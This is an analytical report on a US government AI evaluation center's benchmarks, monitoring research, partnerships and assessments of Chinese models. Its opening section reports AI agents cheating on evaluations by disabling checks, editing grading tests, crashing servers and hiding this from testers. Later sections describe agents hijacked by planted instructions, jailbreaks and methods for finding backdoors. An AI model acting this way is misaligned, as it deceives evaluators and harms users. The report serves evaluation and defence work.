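A benchmark can also mislead when a model finds a way around the task. This happens mostly with agents, which can search the web, run programs and change files. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a late 2025 post on the center's blog, Hamin and Edelman count it as cheating when a model exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the tester built it. They distinguish *solution contamination*, where the model obtains information that reveals the answer, from *grader gaming*, where it satisfies the automatic scoring program without doing the intended work.

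The center built an AI tool to search the logs of its own past tests for cases like these, and people checked each successful one that it reported:

| Benchmark | Intended task | What some models did instead | Share of runs solved this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden text | Found a published solution on the web | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a past bug in open-source software | Looked up a later version in which someone had fixed it | 0.1% |
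| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a past bug in open-source software | Disabled the check that was failing | 0.2% |
| The center's version of CVE-Bench | Exploit a particular known flaw in a server | Crashed the server by overloading it | 4.8% |

The shares are lower bounds, since the tool may have missed cases. Most are tiny, but 4.8% is enough to matter, especially because the cheating was concentrated in a few tasks with loopholes that several models found. The center's CVE-Bench results cover only 15 tasks, so a model that solves one by crashing the server gains almost 7 points over an equally skilled model that attempts the exploit and fails. Loopholes therefore penalize models that follow the instructions more closely, as NIST's *AI models can cheat on evaluations?* points out.

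The model doesn't deserve credit for crashing the server, because the tester wanted to know whether it could exploit a specific flaw, which takes much more skill than flooding a server with data. Crashing a server is a real attack and would count if the test were about disruption, but the center's definition deliberately depends on what the tester intended. Whether the model could have understood that it was breaking the rules doesn't affect the validity of the score.

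Failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI’s agent evaluations* reports that all 14 models examined for it tried at least once to guess the hidden text on Cybench, and none succeeded. Some models changed the tests that would grade their bug fixes, but this didn't work because the scoring system restores the original tests before grading.

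Those results come from models released up to the summer of 2025. In July 2026 CyberScoop reported on newer tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, in which every model examined for cheating attempted it, including several versions of GPT-5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The models often didn't mention the cheating in their written reasoning and didn't reliably admit it when the testers asked, which is a problem for reviewers who rely on a model's account of its own work. But the logs still record the commands an agent runs, so the center's approach of searching full transcripts remains a good one.

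Hamin and Edelman suggest that evaluators review transcripts, close loopholes, state the rules clearly in the instructions, and agree on what an agent may do in each benchmark. Agreement is probably the hardest, because restrictions have drawbacks. The center had given agents internet access on SWE-bench Verified so that they could install the software they needed, and some used it to look up the fix. Scale AI found that blocking a single website, Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks, reduced models' performance by about 15%. Scores from tests with open internet access may be inflated by far more than the center's figures indicate.

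### Watching models after release

Even a well-run test before release takes place in controlled conditions, and some models can detect that they are being tested. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-4) therefore examines how organizations monitor AI systems already in use. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops, whose participants included people from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts.

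Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories: whether a system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure gives consistent service, how well it serves the people using it, whether it is secure against attack and misuse, whether it complies with rules, and what its large-scale effects are. The published papers focused relatively more on security, while the workshop participants talked more about human factors, such as the quality and transparency of what the system tells its users. Rao and colleagues take this as a possible sign that researchers have neglected human factors.

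The report mostly catalogs problems. Participants complained that they had no trusted standards to monitor against and often did not know what to measure. A developer may not know how people use its model unless the company that built a product on it keeps records and shares them, and that company may be unable to share them because they contain personal data. Employees may also use AI through their personal accounts, where their employer can't see it. Incident databases each have their own criteria for what to include, and one participant still did not know where to report a model's bad behavior, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw.

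Having people check a system's outputs may not work at scale, because reviewers can't keep up with a fast system that millions of people use. Using a second AI model as the judge is faster but raises the same questions about reliability.

Rao and colleagues set out to document the gaps, and they offer few solutions. They note practitioners' repeated calls for guidance on methods such as field studies and incident monitoring. The report is a useful starting point, but an agency that needs to monitor its chatbot next month will find little it can follow. The report is only partly a product of the Action Plan, since the workshops took place in April and May 2025, before the plan came out. Four of the eight authors had left NIST by the time the report appeared, which can't have helped the center produce the guidance practitioners wanted.

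### Testing models for federal agencies

The plan's action on guidelines is specifically about federal agencies. The center's most direct response is a memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the whole government. The two signed it in March 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026). The memorandum concerns USAi, GSA's secure platform where federal employees can try AI models before their agencies decide what to buy.

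GSA supplies the platform and its connections across the government. According to GSA, the center supplies testing tools and advice on methods, helps choose benchmarks and interpret the scores, and helps with hands-on tests in real federal work. The two also planned to produce guidelines and checklists for other agencies, and tools for measuring how a system performs after an agency adopts it.

Testing in real work is the most promising part. General benchmarks can narrow the field, but they can't show an agency that processes disability claims whether a model will misread its forms. The center knows how to design a test and GSA has access to the people who do the work, so the partnership makes sense on paper. (Whether a model meets the government's rules on ideological neutrality is a separate procurement question, and not one for the center.)

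By early December 2026, almost nine months after the announcement, neither agency appeared to have published the guidelines, the checklists or any test results. Agencies may be using internal versions, but the plan called for published guidelines, and small agencies without AI specialists would benefit most from them.

NIST's announcement also overstates the center's part in the plan. It says the plan tasks the center with supporting the science of measuring AI models, though that action names NIST but not the center. The overstatement is small because the center is part of NIST, but it makes it harder to tell which tasks the center itself is responsible for.

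### Testing without sharing secrets

Nine days after the GSA announcement, NIST announced an agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes free software for analyzing data that its owner doesn't want to hand over. The agreement is a CRADA, like the one with Scale AI, and NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) gives its purpose as research on evaluations in which the model, data or benchmark must stay confidential.

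Confidentiality complicates many tests besides the classified ones. Hospitals and employers have records that would make tests much more realistic, but privacy law or commercial interests prevent them from sharing those records.

OpenMined's main contribution is its software, notably PySyft, which lets researchers analyze data that stays on the owner's computers. A researcher submits code, the owner inspects and runs it, and the researcher gets back only the approved result. If this worked for frontier models, the center could measure a model without either side giving up its secrets, and the government would have fewer copies of valuable weights to protect from theft.

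Frontier models are a difficult case, however, because the secret questions and the secret model still have to be brought together on some computer, and whoever controls it could in principle look at both. Protected hardware or encrypted computation can reduce this risk but makes the evaluation slower and more complex. NIST's announcement describes OpenMined's software more clearly than what the center will supply, which is presumably experience in designing evaluations and knowledge of what developers will accept.

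NIST's examples are more ordinary. It hopes the research will help people measure effects such as gains in workers' productivity, for which the confidential material would be a company's records. Such tests would be easier to arrange than ones with classified questions, and they would also serve the administration's wish to speed up AI adoption.

No results from the agreement seem to be public yet, but eight months is a short time for a research project. The center's partnership with Scale took twenty months to produce DualChem.

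### The consortium and the missing meetings

The Action Plan also called for the Commerce Department to convene the NIST AI Consortium, a group of companies, universities and other organizations that advise NIST and do research with it. On 29 May 2026, NIST dropped "Safety" from the existing group's name, invited new members and set up six task groups. The consortium belongs to NIST as a whole, but the center held one of the three workshops behind the monitoring report with consortium members.

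Several of the task groups serve programs outside the center. One works on "zero drafts", early versions of standards that NIST hands to a private standards body. That body then runs its usual process, so the text may well change before it becomes a standard. Another group is building tools for ARIA, a NIST program that combines ordinary model tests and red-teaming with field tests on human users. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* quotes a NIST official saying that people take part because they can reveal effects nobody had predicted. A third group works with the intelligence agencies' research arm on the weaknesses of language models, and a fourth is preparing templates for documenting datasets and models.

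The remaining two groups are closer to the center's work. One, which NIST is restarting from the earlier consortium, covers chemical and biological security. The other will identify gaps, barriers and open questions in the science of evaluation. The center had used the same headings to sort the problems of monitoring two months earlier, so the group will need to do more than list them to add much.

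It is hard to judge what the consortium has achieved. In May, FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* found that NIST had never published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. In July, NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* told members that activities should "resume in earnest in August 2026", which suggests that little had been happening.

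The consortium's new rules for members won't make it easier to find out what it is doing. Organizations join by signing a CRADA and must name every employee who takes part, even informally. They may describe the consortium publicly only in a fixed paragraph NIST wrote, and they must clear any op-ed with the agency first. NIST has a fair reason to control the wording, since a company could otherwise present its membership as a government endorsement of its products. But the rule also covers every other kind of statement about the consortium, including a member's complaint that its task group never met.

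The plan separately tasks the center with hosting twice-yearly meetings on building evaluations. By early December 2026, more than sixteen months after the plan, the center should have hosted at least two, but there seems to be no public record of any. The workshops on monitoring don't count because they came before the plan. A NIST workshop on 14 May 2026 drew more than 400 people, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), but it covered how to respond when AI systems fail or come under attack, and NIST's cybersecurity program reported the findings.

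The center may have held closed meetings. Officials from agencies that test for weapons risks would have good reason to limit attendance, and the center already brings them together in the TRAINS Taskforce. But the plan describes wider meetings, where federal agencies and the research community share what they have learned. Researchers who might want to attend would presumably have heard of such a meeting, and an agenda on the center's website would be enough to confirm that it took place.

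### A hidden test from another part of NIST

*NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that on 27 July 2026 NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a voluntary program in which developers submit models for testing on unseen data. NIST names its Technology Test and Evaluation Division, not the center, as the office running it.

The program is starting with large vision language models, which take in images as well as text. According to Defense One (2026), the first tasks involve analyzing images from quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST provides the same data, measures and scoring for everyone, so the results should be comparable. Developers may not train on the test data.

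PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* connected the launch with reports that OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and compromised Hugging Face's platform. Hidden data, which Scale also relied on for DualChem, keeps models from looking up the answers, as the center's logs show some did. But a model can still exploit a badly written scoring program without having seen the questions. This should be less of a problem in tests of image labeling than in tests of agents that can run code.

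Like the center's voluntary testing, the program is limited because developers decide whether to take part, so a company with a weak model can stay away.

NIST has also drafted advice for organizations that need their own tests, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which was open for comment until 6 October. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organization's own goals. The framework could be more useful to the hypothetical housing agency than the center's benchmark draft, since no existing benchmark is likely to cover that agency's work.

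### Should companies choose their own testers?

In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh argue that better methods don't help much if the tester has a reason to please the company whose model it is testing. They write that safety claims about AI still depend entirely on tests by the developer or by outside firms the developer selects, whereas public companies have accredited outsiders audit their books.

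Garcia and Singh want a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards and collect fees from AI companies that opt in. It would also assign an auditor to each company, so that auditors would no longer depend on the companies they examine to hire them again.

Garcia and Singh are right about closed models before release, where even the government testers work by invitation, but "entirely" is too strong. Neither the center nor the British institute is a vendor that OpenAI hired to test GPT-5.5, and anyone can test an open-weight model.

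The clearinghouse is partly modeled on the auditing of company accounts, but its neutral assignment of evaluators would go further. In the United States, an independent board oversees the firms that audit public companies, but each company still chooses and pays its own auditor. Critics have complained about that arrangement for decades, so there are good reasons to go further. But because financial auditing doesn't use neutral assignment, it offers no evidence on how neutral assignment would work.

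The opt-in fee is the weakest part of the proposal. A developer that expects a hostile auditor could stay out, and the companies with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to do so. Insurers or large customers could press developers to join, perhaps by requiring an accredited audit before signing a contract. Without such pressure, the clearinghouse would mostly examine companies that already cooperate with outside testers. It would still make those tests more independent, but it wouldn't reach the developers who worry the critics most.

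Garcia and Singh prefer overseeing private auditors to having an agency do the testing, partly because they expect recent Supreme Court decisions to expose federal agencies to more partisan influence. That fear is reasonable, since the White House reportedly asked the center's staff to answer informally to one of its offices. But it also applies to a federal clearinghouse, because whoever assigns auditors could send a lenient one to a favored company.

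Accreditation could go ahead without the rest of the plan. NIST already accredits testing and calibration laboratories through a voluntary program, and government buyers could favor models that an accredited tester had examined. But an accreditor needs an agreed standard for judging testers. For benchmark tests, the obvious candidate is NIST AI 800-2, which the center would first have to finish.

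## Evaluating Chinese models for capability, cost, security and adoption

Lutnick's list and the Action Plan together call for the center to assess the capabilities, adoption and security of foreign models, check them for backdoors, and assess the state of international competition. The leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so the center can test the models without the developers' cooperation. Outsiders can learn more about how the center works from its reports on these models than from anything it has released about American ones.

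The center has published at least six assessments. These five have the most detail:

| Chinese models | Published | Main American models for comparison | What the center measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | 30 September 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, gpt-oss, Claude Opus 4 | Capability, cost, hijacking, harmful requests, censorship, downloads |
| Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking | 12 December 2025 | GPT-5, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Capability, censorship, downloads |
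| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 May 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | Capability, cost |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | 17 July 2026 | GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview | Capability, hijacking, harmful requests |
| Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 | 23 July 2026 | The American models best at cyberattacks | Cyber capability |

The sixth, from September 2026, covers the cyber capabilities of Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

For the first DeepSeek report, the center ran downloaded weights instead of using the company's service, according to Ticong's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (2025). It did the same with V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, on rented cloud servers. An American company hosting the model itself would get the same weights, and the developer can't change anything during the test. The center's tests don't cover any filters DeepSeek adds to its own app or the data it receives from the app's users.

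Kimi K3 was an exception. The assessment came out four days before the deadline that Moonshot, a Beijing company, had set for releasing the weights, so the testers probably used a hosted copy.

### DeepSeek and Kimi in 2025

The first evaluation used 19 benchmarks, some public and some that the center had built with universities and other agencies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that the best American model beat DeepSeek's best model, V3.1, on almost all of them. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks.

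Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released five weeks later, took eight of the same benchmarks. CAISI (2025) published its scores beside the earlier ones, and six of the eight show the pattern (percentage of tasks solved):

| Benchmark | Best American score | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 73.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| CVE-Bench (exploiting known flaws) | 66.7 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
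| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 66.7 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 86.9 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 90.2 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| SMT 2025 (contest mathematics) | 91.8 | 86.2 | 93.1 |

The center called K2 Thinking only a modest improvement on V3.1. Its apparently larger gain on CVE-Bench, 14 points, amounts to about two more tasks, because the center's version has only 15. In knowledge and mathematics, the Chinese models had nearly caught up with US models, and K2 Thinking scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on SMT 2025. The Chinese models were much weaker at agent tasks.

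DeepSeek's models were also much easier to hijack. In a simulated environment, agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were given. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. In one test, the R1-0528 agents sent phishing emails in 48% of attempts and the American models in none, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. R1-0528 also answered 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.

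NIST reported that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 to perform at a similar level on 13 benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified the American model as GPT-5 mini. An article on CryptoRank objected that the comparison relied on the prices of the companies' paid services, although anyone can run DeepSeek's models on their own machines. It also pointed out that DeepSeek had just released newer models and cut its prices by more than half.

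DeepSeek's price cut alone would have reversed the result. A job that cost $1.00 with V3.1 cost about $0.65 with GPT-5 mini. At half the old price, DeepSeek would have charged $0.50 for the same number of tokens (the word fragments by which AI companies bill), about 23% less than GPT-5 mini. The objection that users can run the model privately is weaker than it sounds, because somebody still has to pay for the hardware.

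### The eight-month lag

The report on V4 Pro was the first of these to quantify the gap clearly. It put the model about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026).

The center combined many benchmarks into one score for each model using item response theory, the method that RAND applied to biology benchmarks. It put the scores on a scale like chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1260, Opus 4.6 scored 999, V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.4 mini scored 749.

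V4 Pro was therefore 460 points behind GPT-5.5, which corresponds to an odds ratio of

10^(460/400) ≈ 14

On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 has a 93% chance of success, or odds of about 14 to 1. Opus 4.6, which is 199 points ahead of V4 Pro, would have a 76% chance.

The center measured the lag in months by finding when an American model first reached V4 Pro's level. It identified GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. If GPT-5 also scored about 800, the American frontier rose 460 points in those eight months, or about 57 a month. At that rate, the 28-point margin of error on V4 Pro's score is equivalent to only about two weeks.

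The choice of benchmarks matters far more. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, V4 Pro was about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. These are the center's scores, including those it later published for GLM-5.2:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive (hacking challenges) | 70.5 | 32 | 39.3 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78.0 | 43.8 | 41.7 |
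| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79 | 46 | Not reported |
| ExploitBench (writing exploits) | 40.7 | Not reported | 21.4 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 81.0 | 73.6 | 75.3 |
| FrontierScience (science olympiad problems) | 79.0 | 73.5 | 74.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond (very hard science questions) | 95.5 | 90.4 | 91.4 |
| Average of three mathematics contests | 98.4 | 96.4 | 97.3 |

V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 mainly on three benchmarks, CTF-Archive, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, where the gap averaged about 35 points. On the other six, it averaged about 4 points. Outsiders can't inspect PortBench or the ARC-AGI-2 questions the center used. CTF-Archive is public, but the center ran V4 Pro on only some of its tasks and estimated the rest of the score statistically.

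The center gave equal weight to five subjects in its V4 Pro evaluation. Cyber and abstract reasoning had one benchmark each, so those two tests account for two-fifths of the result.

There are still good reasons to rely on those tests. A benchmark on which every model scores 96% can't show a difference between them, and a developer can't train on questions it has never seen. The center also says it committed to its benchmarks in advance rather than picking them by their results, while DeepSeek, like any developer, was free to report the benchmarks that suited it. The eight-month figure is probably more accurate than two months for unfamiliar work, but too pessimistic for a customer whose tasks resemble the well-known benchmarks.

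### What V4 Pro cost to use

For the cost comparison, the center looked for American models that performed about as well as V4 Pro on public benchmarks and cost at most slightly more per token. Only GPT-5.4 mini qualified. The center then compared the average cost of tasks that both models solved. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41% more.

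The range is so wide because the two companies price tokens differently:

| Price per million tokens | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Repeated input, stored from an earlier request | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

V4 Pro charges $1.74 per million input tokens and $3.48 per million output tokens, so reading a 1,000-token question and writing 20,000 tokens of reasoning costs about 7.1 cents. The same work costs about 9.1 cents with GPT-5.4 mini, which makes V4 Pro 21% cheaper in this example.

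An agent working through a large body of files might read 100,000 new tokens, reread a million stored ones and write 10,000. That costs about 22.3 cents with V4 Pro and 19.5 cents with GPT-5.4 mini, so V4 Pro is about 15% more expensive. These examples assume that both models use the same number of tokens, which is rarely true. A model that reasons at greater length can lose its price advantage entirely.

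Counting only tasks that both models solve leaves out the money spent on failures. This omission would matter if one model failed much more often, but these two scored nearly the same on most benchmarks.

In seven months, the center went from finding an American cost advantage to finding a Chinese one on most tasks. Its GLM-5.2 report doesn't compare costs, so the center hasn't shown whether the Chinese advantage lasted.

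### GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The center finished its assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July (CAISI, 2026). It tested a compressed version that stores the model's numbers with less precision, because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its own users. To check that compression and setup had not damaged the model, the center reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores. It also used Z.ai's recommended wording for mathematics questions, without which the scores were 5–10% lower.

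CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) called the model probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It was similar overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and in cyber capability to Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, a lag of about six months overall and four months on cyber. Z.ai placed the model between Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found that it scored 42% on PortBench, well below the 60% scored by the older Opus 4.6.

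The apparent narrowing of the gap from eight months to six between April and June may be partly due to a change of tests. GLM-5.2 was only slightly better than V4 Pro on most of the benchmarks used for both, and slightly worse on PortBench. The July results also leave out ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 points.

GLM-5.2 did better on security than the DeepSeek models of 2025. The center tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on it in a simulated office with email, calendar and documents, and none worked. The center then used an automated system that keeps inventing attacks until one succeeds. GLM-5.2 resisted this system longer than other open-weight models did, but not as long as the American closed models. The second test is more informative because real attackers adapt. NIST had learned this from an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted known attacks much better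 than its predecessor but did far worse against new ones written for it.

The results on harmful requests were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber questions, and public jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. But it never refused when the center gave it ten exploit development tasks. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did.

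The center deliberately ran the American models with their external filters on, as the public gets them, and GLM-5.2 without any, as a company hosting it would run it. This is the right choice for measuring what a criminal can easily obtain. The center warned that anyone who hosts an open-weight model can remove its refusals altogether, so a good score for refusing requests offers limited protection.

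### Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and cyberattacks

The next two assessments covered only cyber capability. The center assessed Kimi K3 with Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and they published the results within a week of the model's release. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, while the strongest American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

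The center had given GLM-5.2 only 21.4% on the same benchmark six days earlier, with a standard error of 0.9. The difference between the two scores is a third of K3's eight-point lead. The two institutes didn't explain it, but it may come from the setup.

K3 reached step 17 on average in the 32-step simulated attack on a company network that the British institute had used to test GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 averaged step 11, and the best American models averaged step 28.5. K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The network had no defenders, so even consistent success would show only that K3 can break into small, weakly protected systems.

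Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back its weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The center published its assessment on 17 September and found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far.

Anthropic's researchers were more alarmed. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that the model could build complete exploits on its own, as Anthropic's Mythos Preview could five months earlier. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Anthropic sells a competing product and benefits from the view that closed models are safer, but the center's tests of GLM-5.2 and K3 suggest similar conclusions.

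A lag in months is a poor measure of how far ahead defenders are, because the center measured the American models' capabilities with their outside filters off. Criminals can't normally buy that version, but they can download the Chinese model. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, put the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at a few thousand dollars in computing.

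### Looking for backdoors

NIST appears to have announced no backdoor in any of these models. This is weak evidence that there are none, because the assessments of V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and K3 describe no search for backdoors, and NIST's summary of the first DeepSeek evaluation doesn't mention a search either.

A tester can look for a backdoor by guessing what might trigger it. For example, the center could give a model the same programming task twice, saying once that the code is for an unnamed customer and once that it is for an American defense agency, and compare the number of security holes. If 3,000 tasks for the agency produced no sabotage, the true rate would be below about 0.1% with 95% confidence (three divided by the number of trials). But models also leave holes in code by accident, so the tester would have to find a difference between two rates, and a backdoor that rarely acts would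 be hard to distinguish from chance variation.

The method can't find a trigger that nobody thinks to test. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion three-word phrases, which would take about 32 years to try at a thousand prompts a second. Finding such a trigger would require examining the model's internals, which researchers can't yet do reliably. The Action Plan's research program on understanding AI systems, which DARPA leads and the center supports, could eventually help more than any benchmark.

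Running the weights on its own servers also limits what the center can detect. Weights can't contact Beijing by themselves, although an agent built on them could try if it had internet access. A developer that wanted to collect users' data or change answers for particular customers could do so far more easily through its own service, which the center did not test. The House committees likewise concluded that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how Chinese models behave.

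### Counting users

The center's evidence on adoption consists mostly of download counts. NIST reported in September 2025 that downloads of DeepSeek models from sharing platforms had risen nearly 1,000% since January. In December the center found that K2 Thinking, a month after its release, had 10% as many downloads from Hugging Face as DeepSeek R1 had a month after its own release, and less than 5% as many as OpenAI's gpt-oss.

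Download counts are hard to interpret. One company can download a model once and serve it to a million customers, while an automated system may download the same file every time it restarts. The counts also leave out people who use DeepSeek's app. Percentage increases depend on the starting point, and DeepSeek became famous only with the release of R1 in January 2025.

Modified copies of Chinese models are another gap. According to CryptoRank's article, developers had built and shared more models based on Alibaba's Qwen than on the models of Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI combined. Someone who downloads one of these under a new name may not know it is based on a Chinese model.

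The House committees requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and the developer of the coding tool Cursor. They concluded that American firms already use Chinese open-weight models widely but that much of this use is hard to track. The center can't demand company records as a congressional committee can, but it could ask the companies it works with or commission a survey. The V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and K3 assessments contain no adoption figures, so this part of the task seems to have lapsed just as Chinese models became more useful.

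### A government with a stake in the result

Lutnick announced the first evaluation by saying, "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." *The DeepSeek Report* (2025), a blog post by the agency Winsome Marketing, reasonably advised readers to separate the data from the celebration. The center is part of a department whose job includes promoting sales of American technology, and it chooses the benchmarks, the American models used for comparison and the unpublished test questions.

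Some of CAISI's choices matter less than critics suppose. Adding a stronger American model makes the Chinese one look worse in a table, but it doesn't change the lag, which depends only on when an American model first reached the same level. The K3 assessment gives no lag in months, so its choice of the "most cyber-capable" rivals does affect how the Chinese model comes across.

The best evidence that the center's results are not rigged is that it has kept publishing findings its department would not have wanted. For example, it found that V4 Pro was cheaper than its American rival on most benchmarks and that GLM-5.2 resisted every public hijacking attack. The British institute, whose job is not to promote American industry, also put its name to the K3 results.

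PortBench remains a problem because it accounts for a good part of the gap in software engineering and only the center can run it. The center promised a fuller description in May 2026. Publishing the questions would ruin the test, but an outside laboratory could run it under a confidentiality agreement and report whether it got similar scores.

Another complaint is that the evaluations take too long. *Red Lines*, a 2026 CNAS report that the Chinese site Huxiu (2026) republished in translation, recommends that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of a major release. The center took 31 days for GLM-5.2 and seven for K3, which it managed by running a narrow set of tests. Three days would allow even less testing, but a short notice about cyber capability, followed by a full report a month later, would help companies decide whether to install the model.

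### How outside estimates compare

Other testers also find that Chinese models are months behind, but their estimates differ. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten in 2025. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a short analysis by Barry for the research group Epoch AI, found that GLM-5.3 matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. According to a summary published by Huxiu, CNAS's *Red Lines* put Chinese AI in general three to twelve months behind American AI.

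| Estimate | Model | Subject | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| The center, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | 8 |
| The center, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 |
| The center, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 |
| British institute, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro | Cyber | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 |
| CNAS, 2026 | Chinese AI in general | Overall | 3–12 |

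The cyber estimates are fairly close. Epoch's is longer than the center's even though GLM-5.3 is a stronger model than GLM-5.2, which suggests that the choice of method can shift the estimate by a month or two either way. The House committees cited the comparison with Mythos Preview to argue that the assumption of a safe six-month lead no longer holds in cybersecurity, but Epoch's figure is almost exactly six months. The committees' stronger point is that six months isn't a safe margin when the model that catches up has public weights.

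CNAS's range is wide enough to include both of the center's overall figures, so it is little help in checking them. The center's latest overall estimate, from July, is for GLM-5.2. The center's assessments of the newer K3 and GLM-5.3 cover only cyber capability, not how far behind those models are in other areas.

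## Measuring censorship and party-line answers in Chinese models

The center's 2025 assessments of DeepSeek's models and Kimi K2 Thinking also tested how the models answer political questions. The Action Plan had asked for evaluations of "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". A model that refuses to discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 is withholding information, but a model can also repeat the party's position by arguing that the army was right to act. A test that looks only for refusals would miss the second kind of response.

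Chinese developers have a legal reason to train their models to censor and to give party-line answers. According to The Washington Times (2025), a 2023 government directive requires developers to teach their models "core socialist values", which in practice means supporting the party's narratives.

### What the center asked and found

Daily Security Review reported that the center's DeepSeek evaluation used 190 free-response questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, which models answer in their own words. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the center enlarged the set and published a "CCP (Chinese Communist Party) alignment score", which it defines as the average percentage of party talking points that a model agrees with when asked a question from the set.

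| Assessment | Questions | Score in English | Score in Chinese | Models compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1, September 2025 | 190 | 5% | 12% | American models, at 2–3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | A larger set | 7% | About 26% | GPT-5, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B, DeepSeek R1 and R1-0528 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, 2026 | None | | | |

The DeepSeek percentages come from Ticong. CAISI warns that the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, so the table doesn't show that K2 Thinking is twice as partisan as V3.1. K2 Thinking's Chinese score was about the same as that of R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model the center had tested. Its English score was much lower, and it showed minimal censorship in Spanish and Arabic. An American company that builds a product on K2 Thinking could test it thoroughly in English and miss the heavier censorship in its Chinese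 answers.

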